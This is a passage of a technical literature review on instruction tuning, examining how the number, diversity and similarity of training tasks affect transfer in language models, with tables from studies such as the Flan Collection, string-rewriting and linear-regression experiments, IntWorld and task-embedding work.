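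Longpre and colleagues caution against expecting further gains beyond 1,800 tasks "without also paying attention to task diversity and quality". Their analysis counts all tasks equally, and their other results show how misleading that can be. They tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several collections:

| Collection | Approximate number of tasks | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
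| Original FLAN | 62 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,600 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| Flan Collection | 1,800 | 50.3 | 52.4 |

The original FLAN beat Super-NaturalInstructions, which has about 26 times as many tasks. This may be partly because a task is defined differently in each collection and partly because Super-NaturalInstructions has an unusual prompt format. Either way, the number of tasks is a poor basis for comparing different collections.

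Removing one source at a time from an equally weighted mixture had a similar result. Super-NaturalInstructions supplies most of the tasks in the combined set, but removing it lowered the MMLU score by only 0.5 points, from 47.3 to 46.8. Removing the program-writing tasks lowered the score by the same amount. Removing the tasks from T0's training set that were not already in FLAN lowered it by 2.6 points, the largest drop for any source.

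The best evidence for adding new tasks over new examples may come from input inversion, which several groups have used to make extra tasks out of old data. The developer swaps the question and the answer, so the model also practices writing a question to fit an answer. When Longpre and colleagues removed the inverted tasks, the zero-shot score on trained tasks stayed at 73.8, but the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7. The inverted tasks reuse text that was already in the mixture, so their benefit must have come from the change in task.

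### The first few hundred examples

Performance on unseen tasks starts improving almost immediately during instruction tuning. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) saved copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model at short intervals during tuning and tested each copy on tasks outside the training set. On Super-NaturalInstructions, ROUGE scores rose from about 15 to over 35 in the first ten steps (160 examples). The loss on the correct answers reached its lowest point within 50 steps (800 examples) on all three collections they tried.

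160 examples can cover at most 160 tasks, with one example each, so the first jump can't depend on thousands of tasks or on extensive training on any one of them. Much of the jump probably comes from learning the answer format, since ROUGE penalises long answers to tasks that require short ones.

This is compatible with the finding that scores keep rising up to hundreds of tasks, because even a short run covers many tasks when the examples are in random order. If each of the 757 tasks were equally likely to come up, 800 examples would include about 500 different tasks. A model that stops improving after 800 examples may already have been trained on most of the variety in the data.

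He and colleagues also changed the order of the training examples. They used a separate model to convert each training and test example into a vector, a list of numbers, and measured each training example's similarity to the test set by the cosine of the angle between vectors. Models trained early on the most similar examples generalised sooner. When the researchers grouped the examples by task instead, the loss on some test tasks dropped abruptly, after 150 steps in one case and 400 in another.

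From this, He and colleagues conclude that zero-shot generalisation is really generalisation from similar examples. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from an experiment on the order of training examples. The experiment shows that similar examples speed up learning, but every ordering contained some, so it does not show how well a model would do without them. An embedding also mixes subject matter with wording and layout, and the early gains may come mostly from the layout.

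### The cost to later fine-tuning

Nearly all the evidence for adding tasks comes from prompting the tuned model. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, tested whether the model also becomes easier to fine-tune on new tasks. They tuned T5-large on 619 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, then fine-tuned it on each of 93 unseen tasks with up to 40 examples. The original pretrained model learned the unseen tasks faster than the instruction-tuned model and reached higher scores. Instruction tuning had made the model better at following prompts but had apparently caused it to lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

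Mueller and colleagues capped the training data at between 10 and 5,000 examples per task, for totals of 6,190 to about 1.5 million. Ten examples per task were enough for strong results, and scores fell with more, both after fine-tuning and when the prompt included solved examples. Wang and colleagues had found only a plateau, at 64 examples per task.

Raising the limit also changed the mixture, because the program drew examples in proportion to the size of each dataset. All tasks had an equal share when the limit was 10 examples each, but the large datasets dominated when it was 5,000. This change in the mixture probably did not cause the decline, since in another experiment proportional shares gave better results on unseen tasks than equal ones.

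The researchers reduced the damage by mixing in one step of ordinary pretraining text for every three steps of instruction tuning. This improved both fine-tuning and prompting, even though the text contained no instructions. Similarly, Aribandi and colleagues had found that their supervised tasks helped when mixed with plain text, but that a model trained on the tasks alone did far worse.

Longpre and colleagues report the opposite effect on fine-tuning. Their instruction-tuned models learned single tasks faster than plain T5 and reached higher scores, including on tasks held out of the instruction tuning. The training data may explain the conflict. Mueller and colleagues used only Super-NaturalInstructions, which performed poorly on its own in Longpre and colleagues' comparison, while the Flan Collection mixes sources and prompt formats. Mueller and colleagues also tested only one model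 size and very small fine-tuning sets. Repeating their test on a model tuned with the Flan Collection would help settle this. Until then, it is safer not to assume that the harm Mueller and colleagues found is general.

### Saturation in newer models

In newer models, the gains from more examples also mostly flatten early, even when the model is tested on the task it was trained on. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information from texts, using between 10% and 100% of the training data. The first 10% produced a large gain, and the gains after 25% were modest. In *SFT-TA* (2025), which is about finding themes in text, most of the improvement came between 100 and 300 examples. Increasing the number to 900 mainly made the results more consistent between runs.

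More data can also hurt performance. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that models in the LLaMA-3 family improved as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then often got worse. The thresholds of 64 and 240 are specific to the model and the task. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead models fine-tuning loss with the same kind of power law used for pretraining loss, and such a law has no definite saturation point.

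A model can be trained for many updates on a small number of examples by repeating them. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions for a fixed 51,200 updates. The model averaged 39% on reasoning benchmarks after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, but 17% after one pass over 51,200 different examples. When adding examples soon stops improving performance, the reason may therefore be how much the model learns from each example. Studies that vary the number of examples without reporting the number of passes are hard to compare.

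### The best number of tasks depends on the budget

The studies behind the common advice mostly added tasks without testing other uses of the same budget. In *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, Jung and Jung (2026) varied both the number of tasks and the dataset size. They used five tasks: programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. Across 51 mixtures, one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, while compatible sets of three worked best with larger ones.

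Diminishing returns would produce this pattern. In the earlier power-law example, halving a task's examples raised its removable loss by 23%, and that percentage is the same at any budget. Halving therefore adds 0.23 to a loss of 1.0, but only 0.06 to a loss that a larger budget has already reduced to 0.25. If the benefit of adding another task stays about the same, a larger budget can support more tasks.

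Other explanations are possible. Jung and Jung tested their models on the same five tasks they trained them on, so adding a task also gave the model direct practice on part of the test. They also found that the choice of tasks mattered, since programming and mathematics helped each other while programming and creative writing interfered. The average effect of an added task may also change with the budget, and Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, prove that this average cannot be separated from an effect of the number of tasks using such data.

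Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *SUPERNOVA*, returned to Super-NaturalInstructions with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on each of 83 tasks separately, ranked the tasks by the resulting score on a set of hard reasoning problems, and then combined the best ones with the same amount of computation. When they ranked the tasks separately for each type of problem, these were the shares of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts:

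| Tasks selected per problem type | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 18.3% | 22.8% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 20.2% |

Two tasks per type did best. However, the method is biased against larger mixtures because each task added from a ranked list scored lower than those before it, a bias that random subsets avoid. The scores also rise and fall without a clear trend, so some of the differences are probably noise.

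In one coding experiment, including some general instructions in the training data helped more than adding many more coding examples. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025), in *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models' Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 20,000 coding examples, and the model averaged 64.2 on four versions of two coding tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions raised the average to 67.1, while using 75,000 coding examples alone raised it to 66.4.

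The comparison with 75,000 examples is close, and only one of the five mixed sets of 20,000 scored higher. On the basic versions of the two tests, mixing improved only the HumanEval score, which rose from 62.2 to 68.3, or about ten problems out of 164. The MBPP score fell slightly, from 75.7 to 75.4. Replacing 5,000 coding examples instead of 2,000 gave an average of 64.5, close to the average with no examples replaced.

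## Synthetic tasks: how many are needed and whether a related one is included

In instruction-tuning experiments, nobody knows how many tasks a model already encountered during pretraining, because the pretraining text contains many translations, summaries and answered questions. It is also unclear what counts as one task in a collection such as Super-NaturalInstructions. Some researchers avoid both problems by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks. A program generates every example, so the researchers know exactly which tasks a model has seen and can add or remove one.

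The results seem to conflict. Models that rewrite strings or fit linear functions handle new tasks once they have trained on enough other tasks. For models that do arithmetic, whether the training mixture includes one particular related task matters more than how many tasks it has.

### Rewriting strings

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, made each task a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. Each rule applies only to the first match, so "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". The model receives the rule and the word, then outputs the new word. Each rule is simple, but a list of such rules, applied repeatedly, can carry out any computation.

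The researchers trained six-layer transformers on 1,000,000 examples in total and tested them on 100,000 examples whose rules were all new.

| Rules in training | Examples per rule | Performance on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | More than 3,300 | Never generalises |
| About 400 | About 2,500 | Rises sharply |
| 1,000 or more | 1,000 or fewer | Always generalises |

More tasks therefore helped even at a fixed budget. A model trained on 100 rules can presumably learn each as a special case, but with thousands, it is easier to learn how to read and apply a rule.

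The threshold of about 400 depends on the rest of the training data. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton varied how often the string to be replaced occurred in each training input, then tested the models on inputs with 1 to 20 occurrences.

| Occurrences in training inputs | 2,000 rules | 1,000 rules | 500 rules | 200 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
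| 10 | 88% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 73% | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 94% | 94% | 62% | 0% |

With 500 rules, varied inputs gave 62% accuracy, while no single input setting gave more than 7%. Varied inputs therefore partly made up for having fewer rules, although they also resembled the test inputs most closely.

A given number of rules also helps less when some are very rare. With 1,000 rules, accuracy collapsed when the researchers made a few rules very common and left more than half with hardly any examples. Models trained on 10,000 rules or more remained accurate under the same imbalance.

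Another experiment varied how much the rules differ separately from how many there are. The researchers restricted the strings in the rules to one of three patterns: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks (abcabc) or mirrored blocks (abccbaabc). Models trained on long repetitions of one pattern learned to apply new rules of that kind, but scored zero on rules with fewer repetitions or no pattern. Mixing the first two patterns in training did not help. Models trained on all three reached high accuracy with 5,000 rules, but still failed with 500.

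Many rules of a single kind were therefore not enough, nor were a few rules of three kinds. The researchers do not report results for the other two pairs of patterns, so mirrored blocks plus one other pattern might have been enough.

### From strings to code and general instructions

Pretrained models can already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-2-7B a harder task: replacing a word in a sentence and encrypting the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. In 40% of the examples, the sentence did not contain the word, so the correct answer was the unchanged sentence. After training on few rules, the model got only these easy cases right. When it trained on more rules with the same number of examples (40,000), it also learned to replace and encrypt.

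In *ONLY-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) then tested models on algebra. The model had to find the part of a long expression that fitted a rule, such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), and rewrite that part. With 50,000 examples in total, Mistral-7B did better on unseen rules when the training set contained more rules. The researchers also trained a model to specialize in a few rules, aiming for it to handle more complicated expressions than it had trained on. Including some examples of other rules helped, but including too many made the model worse.

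The coding experiments show the same rise and fall. Replacing a tenth of 20,000 coding examples with general instructions improved DeepSeek-Coder, as the previous section described. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain for CodeQwen-7B, whose average rose from 65.4 to 68.1. Splitting the 2,000 replacements between general instructions and worked reasoning problems gave 68.5. With 3,000 replacements, however, adding reasoning problems lowered the score from 67.9 to 67.1. Differences this small could easily be noise.

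A third comparison, with 4,000 replacements, is unreliable. The reported scores for general instructions alone are identical for CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder on all four tests, which looks like a copying error.

DeepSeek-Coder averaged 66.4 when trained on 75,000 examples. Replacing 1,000 of them with general instructions raised the average to 68.1, while replacing 15,000 with an equal mix of general instructions and reasoning problems lowered it to 65.9. A small amount of other material seems to help a specialized model, but the best amount is uncertain.

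For a general-purpose model, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, coding and logic problems, with or without 10,000 examples from OpenOrca, a broader instruction dataset. They kept the total number of examples the same in each comparison.

| Total examples | All tests, UltraInteract only | All tests, with OpenOrca | Without instruction-following tests, UltraInteract only | Without instruction-following tests, with OpenOrca |
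|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 39.1 | 44.9 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| 40,000 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| 60,000 | 40.4 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| 80,000 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 51.9 |

The mixed set of 20,000 examples beat 80,000 examples of UltraInteract alone on the overall average. But most of the advantage comes from tests of whether a model follows detailed instructions, a skill UltraInteract gives little practice in. On the other tests, the gain from mixing shrinks from 1.8 points at the smallest size to 0.3 at the largest. The researchers conclude that diversity matters more than quantity. Similarity would explain their table about as well, since OpenOrca resembles the tests that improved most.

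### Fitting linear functions from examples in the prompt

The string-rewriting experiments show that the number of tasks can matter, but they don't show what the failing models were doing instead. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem that lets researchers calculate the best possible answer under each strategy.

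Each task is a list of weights w, and the model has to predict a number y from a list of inputs x:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Dx_D + noise

For example, if a task has two inputs and the weights (2, −1), then x = (3, 1) gives y = 6 − 1 = 5, plus noise. The main experiments used eight inputs. A prompt contains up to 16 pairs of x and y from one task, and the model must predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The prompt doesn't include the task's weights, and the model's own weights stay fixed, so this is in-context learning.

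One strategy is to memorise the training tasks. The model compares the examples in the prompt with every task it has stored, and trusts each task according to how well it fits:

trust in task i ∝ exp(−(sum of task i's squared errors) / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance, which was 0.25. Suppose a model has stored only the tasks (2, −1) and (1, 1), and the prompt pairs the input (3, 1) with the output 5. The first task predicts 5 and the second predicts 4. The second therefore counts e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as much as the first, and the model bases its next answer 88% on the first task. If the prompt came from a new task with weights (1, 2), which also gives 5 for that input, the model could only blend the two tasks it has stored.

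The other strategy is to estimate the weights from the prompt, with no list of known tasks. The best method here is ridge regression, which fits the examples while keeping the weights fairly small:

estimated w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y is the list of answers, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression works about as well on new tasks as on the training tasks. But memorising works better on the training tasks, so a model that fully minimised its training loss would memorise.

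Raventós and colleagues trained each model on 128 million prompts and varied the number of tasks the prompts were drawn from. With up to about 64 tasks, the models behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the models' predictions gradually approached those of ridge regression.

The researchers then gave the models more prompts for the same set of tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra prompts made the models less like ridge regression and hurt transfer to new tasks, while above it they did the opposite. As the number of training tasks grew, models started improving on new tasks well before this threshold. Transfer therefore depends on both the number of tasks and the amount of data for each.

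The threshold varied with the set-up. For a smaller model, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Doubling the number of inputs from 8 to 16, and again to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time. This increase is modest compared with the range of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Penalising large network weights during training lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

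### A race between two solutions

A later experiment helps explain why such thresholds exist. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences that moved among ten states. Each task was a table of probabilities for the next state given the current one. A model could work out which training table had produced a sequence and look up the probabilities for the next state. It could also count which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which is the only one of the two methods that works for a new table.

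The part of the network that counts took about the same time to form regardless of the number of tables. With few tables, memorising formed first. With more, counting formed first, but the model could still switch to memorising if training continued. With more still, the model kept counting, apparently because it could not store the tables reliably. Gibson and colleagues therefore propose two thresholds in the number of tables, the first set by how quickly each solution forms and the second by how much the network can store, though the evidence for the second is less direct.

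Two theoretical studies describe similar behaviour. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) models documents as mixtures of topics. When there are enough topics, a general solution appears first and a specialised one later replaces it. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

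A model's performance on new tasks may thus depend on when its developer stops training. The number of tasks needed therefore depends on the model and its training run as well as on the tasks.

### Coverage as well as number

Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* examines new tasks from a different distribution. The researchers treated each list of ten weights as a direction in space and trained models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, which form a cap on a sphere. They then tested the models on directions across the rest of the sphere.

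Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap but worse on tasks outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well on all new tasks, including those almost opposite the centre of the cap. With noisy answers, the change came at about 135°.

In the grid of 480 models, those trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks, even ones inside the training cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded only on new tasks inside that cap. Models succeeded everywhere when their training tasks were both numerous and widely spread, and a wider spread partly compensated for having fewer tasks.

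The result is a little less striking than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, and the models only had to generalize to the small remaining region. But the change also came at about 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75% of the sphere, so the covered share alone does not determine the threshold.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* finds a firmer limit on which new tasks a model can learn. If some training tasks use only the first two inputs and the others use only the third and fourth, the trained model can learn a task that combines all four, given a long enough prompt, but not one that depends on a fifth. The researchers prove this for a simplified transformer and observe the same pattern in a GPT-2 model. When a new task lies at an angle θ to the space spanned by the training tasks, the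 error from the missing directions is proportional to sin²θ, so at 30° it is a quarter of its maximum.

The tasks in a narrow cap also span all ten dimensions, but models trained on them still failed on tasks outside the cap. So for an ordinary transformer to succeed on a new task, it seems necessary but not sufficient that the task is a combination of training tasks.

Adding tasks can worsen performance if they come from the wrong distribution. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived the error of a simplified transformer when the training and test tasks emphasise different directions. More training tasks lowered the error when the two matched well but could raise it when they matched badly, presumably because the model learned more precisely which directions it could ignore. The researchers' measure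 of the match also predicted how well ordinary transformers performed on the same kind of problem.

Spreading the training tasks more widely involves a similar trade-off. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), including more extreme tasks improves performance on tasks far from the typical one but worsens it on tasks like those in training.

### Arithmetic: one related task

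The regression tasks all have the same form, so they are a poor model of a mixture containing translation, coding and trivia. Meng and colleagues built two collections whose tasks vary more in what they require. One of them, IntWorld, has 16 tasks on whole numbers for pretraining and four others held out for testing. The pretraining tasks include adding, finding the greatest common divisor, reversing digits and computing factorials.

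The researchers pretrained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned each model on 20 examples of a held-out task, so transfer here involves changing the weights. The clearest results are for predecessor (subtracting 1 from a number), whose closest relative is successor (adding 1).

| Pretraining | Correct on predecessor after 20 examples |
|---|---|
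| None (random starting weights) | 0% |
| 4 tasks, without successor | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, with successor | 72.2% |
| The same 8 without successor | 16.6% |
| 16 tasks, with successor | 21.0% |
| 16 tasks, twice as many steps | 36.1% |

Removing the successor task lowered performance by 56 points. The other seven tasks each got slightly more training as a result, so the drop wasn't caused by too little training on them. There were only three runs with successor and three without, and results varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 10.5 and 13.2 points, respectively), but the gap is large enough to be convincing.

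The 16-task mixture did much worse than the 8-task one, even though it included two close relatives, successor and subtraction. One reason is that each task got half as much training, but doubling the steps to make up for this closed less than a third of the gap. The small network may also have lacked the capacity to learn all 16 tasks well. Accuracy on addition, for example, fell from 86% with 8 tasks to 35% with 16.

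With 100 examples of the predecessor task instead of 20, the 8-task model reached 98%, the 16-task model 83%, and a model with no pretraining 15%. The extra target data therefore made up for much of the larger mixture's disadvantage.

Including related tasks in pretraining was often not enough for good transfer. After 20 examples, the 8-task model scored 8.2% on modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a third number), even though it had been pretrained on both addition and remainders. It scored 0.9% on finding the least common multiple and zero on sorting a list. Predecessor may be a special case, because a model that can already add 1 needs only a small change to subtract 1.

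### Permutations: no clear gain from 16 tasks

PermWorld, the other collection, has 32 properties of permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. For instance, the ordering 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents, which are places where a number is followed by a smaller one. Meng and colleagues repeatedly split the properties into two groups of 16, pretrained models on up to 16 properties from one group, and tested them on properties from the other.

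After fine-tuning on 20 examples per property, accuracy rose from 16.6% with one pretraining task to 33.6% with 16, but a model with no pretraining scored 34.3%. Always giving the most common answer would score 32.8% across the held-out properties, so the 16-task model and the model with no pretraining may have learned little more than which answers were common.

However, the comparison was unfair to pretraining because the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained models with a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) 30 times smaller than the one for the untrained models. Pretraining on 16 tasks gave an advantage of 11.7 points when both kinds of model used the small rate, and 3.0 points when both used the large rate. The 3.0-point figure is probably closer to the practical benefit, because an untrained model can learn little from 20 examples at the small rate.

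More tasks did seem to improve what the models represented internally. The researchers froze each transformer and tested how well a linear formula could predict held-out properties from its internal activity. For integers, the share of variation the formula explained rose from 20% with one pretraining task to 37% with 16. For permutations, the share rose from 21% with one task to 31% with eight, and was 30% with 16. A network with random weights scored 22% on permutations.

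Researchers could extract the most information about new tasks from the integer models trained on 16 tasks, but these models were much worse than the 8-task models at learning the predecessor task. Information that can be extracted from a network may not be in a form that the model can use after a few examples.

### How both results can be true

All string-rewriting tasks require the model to find the first match and replace it, and all regression tasks require it to estimate the weights from the examples. Because the tasks in each setting share a procedure, every training task is closely related to every new one. The number of tasks affects whether the model learns the shared procedure or a list of special cases. In this report's terms, these mixtures have a high task count but fairly low diversity.

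The integer tasks share no such procedure. Training a model on factorials does not teach it to sort, and adding a task improves performance on the predecessor task only if it trains something that task requires. Each added task also leaves less training for the others, so one well-chosen task can help more than eight others.

In the experiment with patterned strings, models succeeded on unrestricted rules only when they were trained on many rules of several kinds. Similarly, in the regression experiments with caps of different widths, the models needed enough tasks and a wide enough spread of tasks.

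Natural language tasks probably lie between these extremes. A collection might contain hundreds of classification tasks that share a procedure and only one or two that involve rewriting a question. If each group has its own sharp threshold, performance averaged over many targets would still rise gradually as tasks were added. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the steady gains in instruction tuning.

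### What carries over to large models

The exact thresholds almost certainly do not carry over to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and extrapolating from them would be guesswork. Across these small models, the thresholds ranged from a few hundred tasks to tens of thousands, and changed with the model's size, the form of the task and the training method. In the regression experiments, enlarging a small model raised the threshold, but widening a bigger one had no effect.

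Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are. For example, a web page with a recipe could count as practice in giving instructions, converting units or writing lists.

The three designs also test different abilities. The string models follow a rule stated in the prompt, the regression models infer one from examples, and the integer models learn a new task by fine-tuning. A large model might need many training tasks for one of these abilities and few for another.

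The finding about related tasks is perhaps the hardest to test in large models. In IntWorld, removing the successor task from pretraining removes all direct practice at adding 1. But a model pretrained on much of the public web has almost certainly seen a lot of counting, so leaving successor out of its fine-tuning data would change very little. If a large model does well on a task that seems new, that may be because its pretraining included a closely related task that nobody has identified.

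## Does similarity between two tasks predict transfer?

In the arithmetic experiments, training on adding 1 prepared a model for subtracting 1 better than training on any other task did. Those two tasks are obviously similar. It is harder to tell which tasks are similar to answering questions about a passage, and testing each candidate requires a separate training run. Researchers have therefore looked for a score that they can calculate with little compute to predict how much training on one task will help with another.

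### Transfer among 33 tasks

A well-known early attempt is by Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*. They took 33 datasets, 11 each for classification (including some that score pairs of sentences), question answering and labelling the words in a sentence, and tested every pair. In each run, they fine-tuned BERT, with 110 million parameters, on the source task and then on the target task. The baseline was BERT fine-tuned on the target alone:

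relative gain = (score with the source − score without it) / score without it

They repeated this with all the data, with the target task cut to 1,000 examples, and with both tasks cut to 1,000, which gave more than 3,000 combinations. The table shows the average gain from the best source task of the same type as the target.

| Type of target | All data for both | All source data, 1,000 target examples | 1,000 examples of each |
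|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 6.3% | 56.9% | 23.7% |
| Question answering | 9.5% | 63.3% | 49.3% |
| Labelling words | 0.5% | 20.9% | 10.2% |

Averaged over the three types, the gain was 5.4% with all the data and 47.0% when only target data was scarce. We would expect this difference because additional data has diminishing returns. A developer who has to choose a source in advance will usually gain less, because each figure is for the best source, identified after the runs.

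When target data was scarce, a source dataset's similarity to the target often mattered more than its size. The best source for MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, was STS-B, which contains sentence pairs scored for how close they are in meaning. STS-B has 7,000 examples, while the largest inference dataset has 570,000. The best source for WikiHop, where answers depend on combining several facts, was HotpotQA, the only other dataset of that kind.

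Task similarity explains other results less well. When every source dataset was cut to 1,000 examples, STS-B was the best source for 6 of the 11 classification tasks. Four of those six were inference tasks, for which one would expect another inference dataset to be best. Vu and colleagues suggest that predicting a graded score, as STS-B requires, may prepare a model better than choosing a label. They could not explain why training on part-of-speech tagging (marking words as nouns, verbs and so on) greatly improved performance on DROP, a question-answering dataset, when DROP examples were scarce.

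### Turning a task into a list of numbers

Vu and colleagues converted each task into a vector in two ways so they could predict which source tasks would transfer well without trying them all. They made one of these, the text vector, by running the task's inputs through the original BERT and averaging its internal activity over all the words. They didn't use the task's answers, so this vector mostly reflects the text's topic and style.

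The second vector comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's answers depend on each weight. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on the task and then calculated, for each weight wᵢ:

Fᵢ = average over the examples of (∂ log P(correct answer) / ∂wᵢ)²

The derivative is how fast the log-probability of the correct answer changes as the weight changes. A large Fᵢ therefore means the task depends heavily on that weight. Suppose a network has three weights, and three tasks give the vectors A = (4, 1, 0), B = (8, 2, 0) and C = (0, 1, 4). A and B have a cosine similarity of 1 because they rely on the same weights in the same proportions, while A and C have a similarity of only 0.06.

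For each target, the researchers ranked the other 32 tasks by similarity and looked up the position of the source that had actually helped most. A random order would put it at 16.5 on average. These are the average positions with full source data and 1,000 target examples:

| Ranking by | Classification | Question answering | Labelling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the source dataset | 9.8 | 13.6 | 20.3 |
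| Text vectors | 8.6 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 8.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Both vectors | 8.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The vectors did much better than chance, though for classification a developer would still have to try about eight sources to find the best one. Much of their advantage over dataset size came from distinguishing between types of task, and a developer already knows the type. Among the ten candidates of the target's own type, the difference was large only for tasks that label words, where Fisher vectors ranked the best source at 2.7 on average and dataset size ranked it at 4.3. The averages for the other two types were close, at 3.4 against 3.8 and 2.5 against 2.3.

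This result is from the BERT era. The model was small, had a separate output layer for each task and was always fine-tuned on the target task. A current model may already know much of what BERT learned from these source tasks, so gains of 50% are probably not a good guide to what developers can expect now.

Task vectors can also be unstable. In *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings*, Sileo and Moens (2021) learned vectors for 101 tasks by training one model jointly on all of them, then repeated the training with different random seeds. Between runs, a task kept only about two to four of its ten nearest neighbours, depending on the type of task. Fisher vectors may be more stable than the vectors learned here, but a list of "most similar tasks" from a single run may still be unreliable.

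Fisher vectors are also awkward to use with LoRA, now a common way to fine-tune. LoRA freezes the model's weights and adds to some of them the product of two small trained matrices, B and A. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves the model unchanged but quadruples the Fisher values for A and quarters those for B. The same fine-tuned model could therefore have many different task vectors.

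### What two tasks can have in common

"Similar" can mean at least five things, and two tasks may be close in one way and far apart in the others.

| What is similar | Example |
|---|---|
| Topic | Summarising a medical report, and translating it into French |
| Answer format | Deciding whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether a comment is toxic |
| Required skill | Working out a shopping bill in a word problem, and writing a program that calculates it |
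| Wording of the instruction | "Given a passage and a question, write the answer", and "Given a passage and a question, say whether the passage contains the answer" |
| The model's internal response | Judging sentiment and answering questions, if both depend on the same parts of the network |

Text vectors mainly capture the first of these, and Fisher vectors are meant to capture the last. A score that fails to predict transfer may measure the wrong kind of similarity for that target, so the interpretation of each study's results depends on the measure it used.

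### Choosing tasks by their instructions

The strongest recent evidence that task similarity predicts transfer comes from one of the simplest measures. *Instruction Matters, a Simple yet Effective Task Selection Approach in Instruction Tuning* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks by their instructions alone, without using any examples. It used a separate model to turn each instruction into a vector, then selected the training tasks whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the target task's.

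They picked five of T0's 35 training tasks for each of 11 unseen datasets, then trained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on 50,000 examples of each selected task. The table compares this selection with other choices of training tasks for models of the same size.

| Training tasks | Number | Average score on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.6 |
| Random | 5 | 43.9 |
| All (T0) | 35 | 50.9 |
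| Most similar, judged from instructions with examples | 5 | 50.6 |
| Most similar, judged from instructions alone | 5 | 55.7 |
| The same, after training the similarity model on these instructions | 5 | 58.0 |
| Best in earlier measurements of transfer | 5 | 57.9 |

The comparison with random tasks is the most useful because both models trained on five tasks and 250,000 examples, so neither the number of tasks nor the amount of data can explain the gap of almost 12 points. However, there was only one random set of five, and it may have been unlucky. The best version of the method also did as well as choosing tasks by measuring the transfer between every pair, and it beat an earlier method based on sample examples, which scored 53.3.

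Comparing tasks by their instructions and examples together led to worse selection than comparing instructions alone. Lee and colleagues think the details of individual examples obscure what the task is. If so, similarity of topic was misleading here, and instructions alone worked better because they leave out most of the topic.

They repeated the experiment with Super-NaturalInstructions, choosing 70 of 756 tasks for each target. On 27 difficult reasoning tasks, training on the selected tasks gave an average score of 36.6, compared with 30.5 for a model trained on all 756. Four of the 27 account for about 60% of that gain. On one of the four, a logic puzzle with three possible answers, the model trained on all 756 scored 13.5, well below what guessing would achieve. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from giving answers in the expected form.

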